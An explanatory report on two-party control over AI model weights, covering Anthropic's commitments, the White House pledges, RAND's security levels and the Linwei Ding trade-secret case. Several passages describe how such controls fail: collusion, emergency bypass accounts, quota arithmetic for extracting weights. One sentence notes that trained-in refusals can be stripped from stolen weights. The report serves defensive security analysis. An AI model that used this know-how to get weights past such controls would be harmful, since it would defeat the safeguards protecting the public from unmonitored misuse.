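# Two-Party Control over AI Model Weights: Security Standards, Developer Commitments and Verification

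## What two-party control over model weights is

Two-party control is a security rule under which a computer system blocks a sensitive action until a second person approves it. AI developers apply the rule to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines two-party control as a system in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason. Engineers also call it dual authorization or multi-party authorization, the general form in which two or more people approve.

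### Why anyone would steal a copy

A language model in use consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that runs calculations with them. Training, which sets the weights, is the expensive part. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at thousands of years of processor time and cited cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word; four tokens make about three words). At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens. These are rough figures from 2024, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one makes a copy attractive. A thief with the weights needs only some computing power and the model's architecture,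 the structure into which the weights fit, and RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts, but a thief can run stolen weights without any of these safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's security staff feared a thief who runs the model on outside machines and questions it for as long as he likes, because they believed the most dangerous help, such as help with biological weapons, takes many exchanges over a long time. Refusals trained into the model are a weak barrier, since someone who holds the weights can probably remove them with a little further training.

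A company cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The thief's file keeps working and can be duplicated without loss, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Because the original stays in place, the owner may not notice the theft. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that leaked online in early 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

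### The insider problem and the Ding case

Most defences face outward. An insider, meaning someone whose job gives them access to the developer's systems, starts on the far side of them. (Developers and researchers draw the boundary of that word in different places, and the differences turn out to matter.)

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he moved more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. In December 2023, less than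 two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Ding took files about chips and infrastructure, not model weights. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. People sometimes cite the case in arguments about weight security as though he had taken a model.

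On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The seven trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. By mid-October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

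*When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of the trial, stresses that Ding used authorised access, routine credentials and approved tools such as cloud storage, and that such conduct can go on for months without setting off an alarm. Google eventually spotted unusual activity and reported it, but by then the uploads had run for about a year.

Two-party control over weights would almost certainly not have stopped Ding, because it would not have covered the files he wanted. Know-how is hard to protect with any single control. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems are spread over source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of this knowledge can pass to an outsider in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard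 because they form one identifiable object, which RAND put at terabytes for the largest models, and an engineer cannot memorize them. The Ding case is therefore good evidence that a trusted employee can take valuable files unnoticed for a long time, but rather poor evidence about how easily someone could take weights the same way.

### One request, step by step

An engineer at a hypothetical AI developer needs to examine the weights of a model that has started to produce garbled answers. She starts with no access to them. She logs in with a hardware key, a small physical device that she must have with her, so a thief who has only her password can't log in. She then writes a justification stating which model she needs, what she intends to do with it, and how long she needs access.

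The request goes to a second person, who also logs in and either approves or refuses it. The software must reject the engineer herself as approver, along with any second account that belongs to her. If the colleague approves, the system issues a temporary credential, a digital pass that works for this engineer, on this model, for perhaps four hours and then expires automatically. The system also writes a log entry that neither of them can edit. It records both names, the stated reason, when the access started and ended and, in a good system, what the engineer did with it.

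Anthropic describes the same core elements in the system it built for its ASL-3 standard: a physical security key, a justification, approval from a second party at the time of the request, and permission that expires automatically. The temporary credential and the tamper-proof log are ordinary engineering that supports these elements.

The definition requires the second person's approval "at the time of the request". A manager who signs a list of approved staff every January has also given a second person's approval, but the people on the list then hold standing access, which is permission that stays in force until someone removes it. The definition asks for time-limited access, which covers one request and then expires. The requirement must also be enforced, because if the engineer could open the file without the pass, the company would only have a policy about two people, not a control.

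The comparison with the vault is also inexact. Two key holders stand at the vault door together, and each sees what the other carries out. A colleague who approves a software request usually judges the reason for it on a screen beforehand, then goes back to his own work. The usefulness of this check depends on whether he knows the task well enough to recognise an odd request and has time to think about it.

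### Four actions the rule may cover

"Access to the weights" can mean several things, and a developer can put one of them under two-party control while leaving the others open.

Reading is the most common form of access to the weights. Machines read them every time the model answers a question, and no one proposes that a human approve each of those reads. The two-party rule applies to access by people, and RAND observed that most of their work does not require flexible access to the full weights. A researcher testing a model's behaviour, for example, can use an interface that accepts questions and returns only answers. If fewer jobs require raw access, reviewers have fewer requests to approve and can give each one more attention.

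Copying means writing the weights to a new place, such as another server, a laptop or an outside account. Anyone who can read an ordinary file can also copy it, so a rule that allows reading but forbids copying works only if the interface or the network prevents readers from making copies. Copying matters most because it is the only action that nobody can reverse.

A developer can also require a second person to review changes to the code that guards the weights. Without that review, an engineer who can alter the approval software, or add a name to the list of approvers, can give herself any access she wants, and the log may show a normal request. Anthropic reported additional reviews on some changes in its repositories for weights and security infrastructure, along with cryptographic signatures that tie each change to its author.

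Two-party control also has to cover the server room, because someone standing in front of a server can pull out a drive or attach a device without the approval software recording it. Badge readers at the door offer only limited protection, because they register the badge and not the person carrying it. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors in the Ding trial said he had an intern use his Google badge several times while he was in China promoting his company, to make it look as though he was at the office. A two-person rule for a server room therefore needs two people whose identities have been verified and who stay together while they are inside.

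### How much exposure the rule removes

One rough measure of the benefit is account-hours, the number of accounts that can access the weights multiplied by the hours they have access. The figures below are for a hypothetical developer over one week (168 hours).

| Arrangement | Calculation | Account-hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people with standing access | 200 × 168 | 33,600 |
| 40 approved grants of four hours each | 40 × 4 | 160 |
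| The same 40 grants, plus five people who keep standing access for emergencies | 160 + (5 × 168) | 1,000 |

Exposure falls by a factor of 210 from the first arrangement to the second. At any given moment, about one account in the whole company can open the weights, down from 200, so a thief who steals an account at random is less likely to get one with access. The security team has only 40 sessions a week to review, and it can compare each session's stated purpose with what the person did. One of Anthropic's own reasons for the control was that signs of an attack stand out better when there is less to monitor.

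The last row shows how fragile the gain is. The five exceptions are few compared with the 200 standing accounts, but they make up 840 of the 1,000 remaining hours. Security engineers would call these accounts a bypass, a route to the weights that avoids the approval step, and in this example they carry most of the remaining risk.

Reducing exposure, measured in account-hours, by a factor of 210 does not reduce the probability of theft by the same factor, because an attacker can choose when to act and an insider can file an access request.

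### What the rule stops, and what gets past it

Two-party control is most clearly effective against a single rogue employee, who can no longer take the weights alone. He has to record a reason under his own name and persuade a colleague to approve the request, which may well deter him. The rule also makes a single stolen account less useful. An attacker who has tricked an engineer into revealing her password still needs her physical key and a second person's approval, and the approver may well ask the engineer what the request is about. Anthropic made the suitably modest claim that the compromise of any one account becomes "less likely" to expose the weights.

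Two-party control cannot, by definition, stop two authorized people who act together. A developer can require three approvers, which takes more time, but this only raises the number of people who must collude from two to three. The control can also fail without collusion if the second person is rushed, deceived or threatened into approving, because the system records the same approval in each case.

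Two-party control fails just as completely if someone can reach the weights without going through the approval system. The emergency accounts in the table allow this. So might a backup copy on a server not covered by the rule, the automated account that loads the weights for everyday use, or a flaw in the approval software. None of these leaves a refused request behind, so a developer's approval records can be spotless even when the weights can be reached without approval.

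Misuse after approval is the hardest of these to detect, because every earlier step has gone as it should. Suppose the invented engineer is dishonest and the weights fill two terabytes. She could copy all of them within her four hours over a connection of about 1.1 gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, so the time limit alone would not stop her. Anthropic has begun to combine two-party control with a limit on how fast data can leave the protected systems. If that limit were 10 megabits per second, she could copy only 18 gigabytes before her access expired, less than one per cent of the model. To take the rest, she would have to give a new reason and get it approved another 111 times.

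## The first proposals and promises, 2023

Anthropic published its definition of two-party control on 25 July 2023. Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies promised to protect model weights from insiders but did not mention a second approver, a requirement often missing from the documents of 2023. Without it, a company can screen its staff, watch them closely and limit access to those who need it, and still let any one of them open the weights alone.

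### Two people for decisions and for code

The general idea was already circulating that spring. Between 26 April and 8 May, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on how much they agreed with 50 statements about what leading developers should do. One statement, labelled "dual control", was that at least two people should make critical decisions about a model, such as putting it into production or changing its training data. Of the 38 people who answered this optional item, 32 agreed and one disagreed.

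Of those who answered, 84 per cent supported dual control, close to the average of 85 per cent for all the practices on the list, so the result does not show particular support for it. The researchers had also chosen people largely for their record in AI safety and governance. The dual control statement concerned decisions, and none of the 50 statements covered whether a second person should approve access to the weights. The nearest one was on tracking every copy of the weights, and 30 of the 39 people who answered agreed with it.

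*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper led by Google DeepMind researchers, came closer to a technical control. It proposed two-party authorization for any change to the infrastructure on which a developer builds and serves its models, with a record of every change that an auditor could follow. This was one example of what new security practices "could include". It would make tampering harder, but the proposal did not address whether one employee could read or copy the weights.

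### Anthropic's case for two-party control

Anthropic went further in July. It called two-party control "necessary" and wanted it on all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models (the most capable models of the day). Read literally, this includes the stored weights, the training data, the code that controls a training run and the servers that handle customer requests. Anthropic then defined the control more narrowly, ruling out persistent access only to "production-critical environments", a phrase it did not explain. A researcher's experimental machine could fit the first description but not the second.

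Anthropic cited older uses of the idea in the most secure vaults, which two people open with two keys, and in manufacturing, food, medicine and financial technology, where companies have several people review important work. It listed standards and laws for each industry, including ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on corporate accounts. The vault rule exists to prevent theft, whereas factory quality rules mainly catch mistakes, and accounting controls catch mistakes and fraud. The industrial examples are therefore better support for having a colleague review code changes than for having one approve access to a secret file.

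Anthropic also wrote that major technology companies already used the control widely to guard against insiders and the most advanced attackers, and that even new laboratories without large resources could adopt it. It named no companies and gave no costs. The claim about small laboratories is plausible for software but less so for staffing. Suppose only three engineers at a start-up understand its training cluster, and one of them needs access at three in the morning. The company has to wake one of the other two, let someone approve a request they do not understand, or keep an emergency account that bypasses approval.

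Anthropic acknowledged that two-party control also depends on other security work. It recommended two sets of software practices alongside the control: the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a scheme for showing where a piece of software came from and whether anyone has altered it. Both help prevent tampering with the approval software.

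Anthropic proposed that governments use their buying power to spread these practices. A 2021 executive order had led to federal purchasing guidelines for secure software, and Anthropic said software companies had invested heavily to keep their federal contracts. It suggested that governments could set similar requirements for AI companies and cloud providers, including two-party control. Because many developers run their models on American cloud providers' machines, Anthropic expected this to work almost as well as general regulation and to take effect sooner.

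Anthropic did not discuss a gap in the argument that affects two-party control. A cloud provider can stop its own engineers from opening a customer's files alone, but the customer normally decides which of its own employees may open them. A developer with no government contracts could rent machines from a fully compliant provider and still let a single employee open its weights, unless the purchasing rule required the provider to impose two-party control on its customers.

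Anthropic wrote only that it "is implementing" two-party controls for its own systems. It gave no completion date and did not list the systems that already had them.

### Insider safeguards without a second approver

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight July commitments. In the third, a company promises to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people "whose job function requires it", set up a robust programme for detecting insider threats, and store and work with the weights in an appropriately secure environment. None of the eight includes a promise that a second person will approve access.

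Limiting access by job settles who may open the weights, while two-party control settles whether they may open them on a given occasion. All 200 people with standing access in the earlier example could keep it under the White House commitments, so long as their jobs required it. The detection programme would then have to catch a thief among them before he finished copying. (Detection does have one advantage: it can also cover files other than weights, such as those Ding took.)

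The companies also promised insider threat detection consistent with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. The standard therefore depended on each company's existing practices, and a company that guarded its secrets poorly could guard its weights poorly and still keep its promise.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than the existing industry frontier. The text's examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the promise did not cover GPT-4's weights when it was announced. Eight more companies joined in September, with the same clause on weights in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) but a different scope. As Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the September commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.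 Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders might have promised nothing about its next model.

In October, the British government also published advice on insider risk that did not ask for a colleague's approval at the moment of access, although Anthropic had called such approval necessary three months earlier. The government had invited leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November, and it issued *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a list of practices, to help readers judge those policies. The chapter on securing weights suggests that developers make their boards responsible for protective security and screen permanent, temporary and contract workers according to the risks of each role. It also suggests training these workers and staying alert to security or personal problems throughout their careers. These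 measures all concern the kind of person who gets access.

### A commitment for future models

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic turned part of its July recommendation into a commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), or RSP. The policy bases the safeguards the company must have on what its models can do. It uses a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help.

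For ASL-2, Anthropic repeated the White House promises on job function, insider detection and a secure environment, and added some general security measures. Multi-party control appears only at ASL-3, where Anthropic wrote that "insider threat programs should be hardened to require multi-party controls". The wording does not specify how many people must approve, which actions need approval, or how long the permission lasts. The same summary adds a little detail about access. Staff would use the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, storage would be central and restricted, and software would enforce the rules as far as possible so that security depended less on people remembering them.

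Anthropic described the summary as a high-level preview. It drew on a then unpublished report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and others. Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its own measures after the report came out, and RAND published the report in 2024.

The RSP was firmer than the July post. Anthropic committed to having the ASL-3 security measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to pausing training if a model approached that level before the measures were ready. The stated aim was to make theft unlikely by non-state attackers and expensive for states. The measures included multi-party control, so on paper it became a condition for training the next class of model.

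The September commitment was also narrower. In July Anthropic had described two-party control as necessary for frontier systems in general, which included Claude 2, but nothing in the September RSP required a second person's approval for access to Claude 2's weights. The two positions don't contradict each other, since a company may run controls that it has not bound itself to run. For the weights it held in late 2023, Anthropic had promised the insider safeguards in the White House text but little about approval.

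Anthropic also kept the power to change the commitment. Its board could approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company counts among its governing bodies. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency. It has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

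### Who was to check

A reader in 2023 could compare the wording of these texts, but had few ways to find out whether a company followed them.

| Text | Second approver | Scope | Firmness | Who was to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July | No | Models beyond the frontier of July 2023 | Voluntary commitment | Nobody |
| Anthropic's post, July | Yes | All systems for frontier models | Recommendation to others, intention for itself | Nobody |
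| Anthropic's first RSP, September | Yes, from ASL-3 | Future models with dangerous capabilities | Public commitment, open to revision | A company officer, reporting to the board and the trust |
| UK government's list, October | No, in its security chapter | Developers of frontier models | A menu of options | Readers of the companies' published policies |

Nobody set up a way to monitor the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues call this a key design flaw. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concluded that many details remained to be decided and that the force of voluntary commitments was unclear.

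Wang and colleagues tried to check the promises from outside by scoring 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The companies did badly on weight security, with an average score of 17 per cent according to the abstract and 22.9 per cent according to a later passage. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Inflection from the original seven.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could have had good safeguards without disclosing them, perhaps for security reasons, and the clause on weights did not require disclosure. A high score would also have been little evidence of two-party control. Following the wording of the commitment, the researchers looked for cybersecurity practices, an insider threat programme and limits on who could access the weights, so a company could earn full marks while letting one employee access them alone.

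The British government relied on publication. It told readers not to treat its list as mandatory policy, and although it mentioned independent audits as one way to verify how a developer manages risk, it assigned nobody to carry them out. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* consists of a few sentences that refer the reader back to the company's blog post. It adds nothing about the company's progress on the controls it was "implementing" in July.

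The RSP required a Responsible Scaling Officer to report every quarter to the board and the trust on how well Anthropic was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies. Before reaching ASL-3, the company would also create a way for staff to report violations anonymously. The ASL-2 measures included external reviews and compliance with SOC 2, a standard under which independent accountants examine a company's security controls. Anthropic did not say that any of these reviewers would test multi-party control, and it did not promise to publish the officer's reports. It would publish the fuller list of security measures, which outsiders could compare with RAND's recommendations, but they could not check the list against Anthropic's systems.

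## What RAND's security levels require, 2024

RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic drew on the unpublished draft for its own policy. The report, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues, describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and lists the measures each level probably requires.

The detailed lists in the appendix to RAND's report call for several approvers when someone changes the code that guards the weights, makes a full copy of them or, at SL5, takes information out of an isolated network. They do not call for two people to approve every access to the weights from SL3 upwards, although a quick reading of the report could suggest this. For engineers who only want to work with the weights, RAND relies more on review by the security team, small numbers of authorised people and a limit on how much data can come out.

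### How RAND built the lists

RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's concluding chapter gives 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so earlier. Six were national security officials, six came from the security industry, and only two specialised in insider threats. The experts often disagreed, and RAND warns that any given recommendation may not have had every expert's support.

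The researchers first compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, which they call attack vectors, and sorted them into nine groups. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used without becoming public.

Two-party control is most relevant to the attacks RAND groups under human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placing a trained candidate in a job at the company. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who he works for. He can pose as someone who shares the employee's wish for more openness, or ask for a trivial favour and later threaten to report it. Requiring a second approver makes his work harder, since he needs two employees, or one employee and a careless colleague, but the same methods work on approvers. An approval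 rule is close to useless in another case RAND lists, where the company's own executives have agreed to let an outsider in, perhaps for money.

Another group covers thefts that bypass the main security system through a configuration mistake, a less secure copy or a second way of logging in. RAND cites, among other incidents, a 2023 press report that Microsoft AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, a kind of leak that an approval step would not prevent.

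The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five kinds of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND initially placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack. The scores are not true averages, because most experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 methods and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND also kept adjusting the lists through further rounds of comments. Its decision to introduce multi-party approval at SL3 therefore rests on structured expert opinion. The researchers did not measure how often a second approver stops a theft.

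### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. The resources in the last column are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Level | What the system can do | Resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Likely stop most professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
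| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far less money but access to sensitive systems |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state support |

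SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. RAND groups them with criminal gangs because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. It defines insiders broadly, giving a senior member of the research team as an example. The definition includes people even if the company trusts them or their jobs require a lot of access. An employee who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service would presumably count as part of an SL4 or SL5 operation, since each category of attacker has all the abilities of the weaker ones.

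RAND treats a security level as an outcome and calls the list of measures for reaching it a benchmark, a different sense of the word from the tests run on AI models. RAND estimates that each benchmark contains the minimum needed for its level, but says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It offers them for information and expects security teams to adapt them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short summary from Irregular, the security company that Lahav runs, describes the benchmarks as "preliminary".

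A developer without a second approver for code changes could therefore claim to reach SL3 by other means, and RAND provides no procedure for settling the matter. A developer could also adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still have its weights stolen by a criminal gang. To interpret a statement that a company "meets SL3", a reader needs to know whether the company means the outcome or the list, and who made the judgement.

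Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now call RAND's original levels for protecting weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a newer set for protecting know-how. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales.

### SL1 and SL2 need no second approver

At SL1, a company gives only the relevant groups of employees access to the weights, and it records which account opened them and when. SL2 adds many of the controls from the earlier example of an access request. Engineers log in with a hardware key, either for every sensitive interaction or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. The system can add entries to its log, but nobody can alter existing ones. The company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them.

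SL2 does not require a colleague to approve a request for access to the weights. The whole relevant development team may have access, and any member can open the weights alone, though the access is recorded. RAND excludes insiders from the threats SL2 must meet, but notes that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The White House commitments of 2023 span more than one of RAND's levels. A company could meet them with an insider threat programme, which RAND introduces at SL3, and a rule limiting access by job, which RAND already expects at SL1.

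### What needs approval from SL3 upwards

RAND requires approval for particular actions. The table is based on the detailed lists in the appendix. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Action | Who has to agree or be there |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Any access to the weights | Nobody else; the system logs it |
| SL3 | Changing sensitive code | At least two approvers, with no way round them |
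| SL3 | Making a full copy of the weights | Several approvers each time, including a key executive |
| SL3 | Any sensitive action | Security staff, who review it before it goes ahead |
| SL4 | Changing the code through which people reach the weights | Approvers as at SL3, with at least 24 hours between proposal and approval |
| SL4 | Entering the protected area | Someone or something that gives a further check, even if two people come together |
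| SL5 | Taking information out of an isolated network | Several approvers, after a strict review |
| SL5 | Working with the system at all | Another trusted and authorised person |

RAND appears to use "sensitive code" to mean any code that can reach the weights and any code or settings that affect the system's security. It requires approval by "at least two people" but does not specify whether the author of a change may be one of them. If the author counts, one colleague's approval is enough, as in Anthropic's definition; otherwise, every change involves three people. The stricter reading is more natural because people do not normally approve their own work, but a developer could defend either.

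The rule against bypasses is much more exact. RAND calls it critical that no one can get a change through without review, whether by using a review tool's "force submit" function, editing the files directly, or exploiting a flaw in the tool. RAND makes no exception for emergencies. The five emergency accounts in the earlier example would break the rule if their holders could use them to change the guarding code.

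Copying the weights requires the most senior approval. A company may need another full copy for a new data centre or a second production system, for example. RAND wants several people to approve each instance of copying, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The approvers agree in advance how many copies the approval covers, and every copy must stay within the company's access controls. Setting a number is sensible because a busy service may need the same weights on many machines, and an executive who had to approve each machine separately would soon stop reading the requests.

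#### Does SL3 require approval to open the weights?

RAND's summary and appendix describe multiparty authorization at SL3 differently. The appendix defines it by a single requirement, which concerns updates to sensitive code. The summary table lists it under access controls for the weights, as one of several examples of how to protect sensitive interactions, so someone who reads only the table will assume that a second person approves each access.

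The appendix also supports a wider reading. RAND introduces its list of access controls by stating that they protect all sensitive interactions, including access to the weights themselves. Another control on the list requires security staff to review any sensitive action before anyone carries it out, which RAND accepts may take a while. Opening the weights is a sensitive action by RAND's definition. A second person therefore looks at the request first, although RAND classes this as review rather than authorization.

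SL3 comes close to Anthropic's idea of two-party control, but the second person belongs to the security team and need not be a coworker. That person probably knows more about attacks than a coworker would, and less about whether an engineer really needs the weights to fix garbled answers. RAND does not say whether the second person must examine every session or may approve a type of work once. The difference is large in practice, and a developer that wanted to do as little as possible would choose one-time approval.

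RAND's rule on standing access is also loose. SL3 allows no one "persistent access", a phrase similar to Anthropic's 2023 wording, but RAND's examples of how to meet the rule are accessing code through a web page instead of a local copy, and permissions that people must renew periodically. A permission that an engineer renews every quarter would qualify, even though it would last about 2,190 hours at a time, compared with four hours in the earlier example.

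RAND suggests that a company at SL3 have a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of its staff if that is more. A start-up with 40 employees would need more than half of them in security. A laboratory that small could perhaps adopt the approval step alone, as Anthropic suggested in 2023, but it could not meet SL3, the level at which RAND introduces that step.

### Who may use the weights, and through what

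At SL3, RAND wants everyone, including authorised researchers, to use the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult, rather than open the file that contains them. It offers three designs for this interface.

Under one of them, the security team checks and certifies a small set of functions. A researcher who is fine-tuning a model (giving it some further training) can send numbers into its first layer and receive the results from its last, without seeing the weights in between. The team has to check each function carefully, because even one that returns only a single chosen weight would let a user collect all of them by calling it repeatedly.

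Another design lets researchers run any code they like on a protected server that releases only a small amount of data per hour. Alternatively, the company can build a network with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. Inside the room, researchers can do what they want with the weights. RAND notes that much existing work fits none of these designs. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives its users the full weights.

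RAND also limits how many people may use the riskier routes to the weights. At most 100 may run their own code on the output-limited servers, 50 may work in an isolated network with direct access, and 20 may make copies. RAND does not explain how it chose these numbers, and its experts disagreed about them. Some were sure that weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people have access, for example in the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND responds that better interfaces ease the conflict, since a researcher who cannot copy the weights is less of a danger.

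A cap alone achieves little, because going from 200 standing accounts to 100 only halves the account-hours, while short grants cut them far more. But a cap makes other measures more practical. RAND wants everyone with access to the weights to be extensively screened every six months, which is much easier with 100 people than with a thousand. It also wants staff to know how to report a worrying colleague, and cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest.

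### Why approval needs an output limit

Two-person approval cannot prevent someone from misusing access after receiving it, or the two people from colluding. An output limit slows a thief in both cases, whatever reason they gave for the request.

RAND suggests a server that lets out 400 kilobytes an hour. In the four-hour session of the earlier example, the dishonest engineer could remove 1.6 megabytes, less than a millionth of her two-terabyte model. (RAND equates this rate with about 100 bits per second but probably meant bytes, since the rate is nearly 900 bits per second.) For more flexible work, each approved researcher could instead have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50.

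The protection this gives depends on how much of the model a thief needs. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its full size. A thief can reduce the precision of each weight to 4 bits and still have a model that works decently. If the original uses 16 bits, this makes it four times smaller. Many models also consist of separate parts, called experts, only a few of which process any one token, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would make the stolen model 16 times smaller, so assuming a tenfold reduction is not especially cautious, and RAND would prefer to assume a larger one.

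The following times for a 1-terabyte model are its size divided by RAND's monthly quota, assuming that everyone involved uses the whole quota for theft.

| People taking part | Full 1,000 gigabytes | Useful 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 months | 100 months |
| 2 | 500 months | 50 months |
| 50 | 20 months | 2 months |
| 100 | 10 months | 1 month |

With the discount, a lone thief still needs more than eight years, and a dishonest engineer with a dishonest approver needs more than four, by which time the model will be old. The quota therefore works well against two conspirators, but much less well against an attacker who has taken over many accounts at once. If he controls all 50 accounts, he can take the useful part in two months. If the company gives quotas to 100 people, the most RAND allows, and he controls all their accounts, he needs only one month. This is why the cap on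 people matters to the quota, and why RAND wants software to watch for unusual increases in outgoing data.

The limit in turn depends on approval. At SL3 software enforces it, so an engineer who could change that software without approval could also raise the limit. Someone who could order a full copy without approval would not need to bypass the limit. These are the two actions for which RAND explicitly requires several approvers. RAND doesn't set out this reasoning, but it explains why the appendix has stricter rules for code changes and copies than for ordinary sessions, in which a thief can take very little. It also fits RAND's general requirement that an SL3 system have two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

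RAND's sample numbers do not fit together well. It proposes keeping a protected server's total yearly output below, for instance, 1 per cent of the size of the weights, or 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. But fifty researchers using their full monthly quotas could take out 600 gigabytes a year. A developer could cite either figure as RAND's recommendation, although the second is 60 times the first.

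The experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would disrupt little work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. RAND concedes that output limits only work for large models. If a 10-gigabyte model became dangerous, one researcher could copy all of it out in ten months, and 50 could do so in about six days. Those times are for the whole model, not just the useful part.

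### SL4 adds a day's wait and a third check

Software that requires two approvers can only check that two accounts approved a change, so an attacker who has broken into two laptops could approve his own change. At SL4, RAND therefore calls for a delay of at least 24 hours between the proposal of a change to the interface code and its approval, which gives other staff time to notice the change and block it. The delay only helps if someone looks during that time, and a change proposed early on a Saturday may well be approved before anyone does.

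Hardware now enforces the output limit, for example through cables that cannot carry more than a certain amount of data, so an approved code change can no longer raise it. Getting around the limit requires physical access to the machines, so the rules for that access need to be tighter too. Guards and electronic systems monitor every way into the protected area at all times, and no one can enter alone or in a pair without further approval or validation. Two dishonest employees with valid badges would therefore have to get past a third check. RAND requires human guards at the entrance but does not specify that a human must carry out this check.

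RAND's sample limit at SL4 allows data equal to 5 per cent of the size of the weights to leave the protected area each year, across all network connections combined. For a 1-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, so extracting the useful tenth of the weights would take two years and extracting the whole model would take 20.

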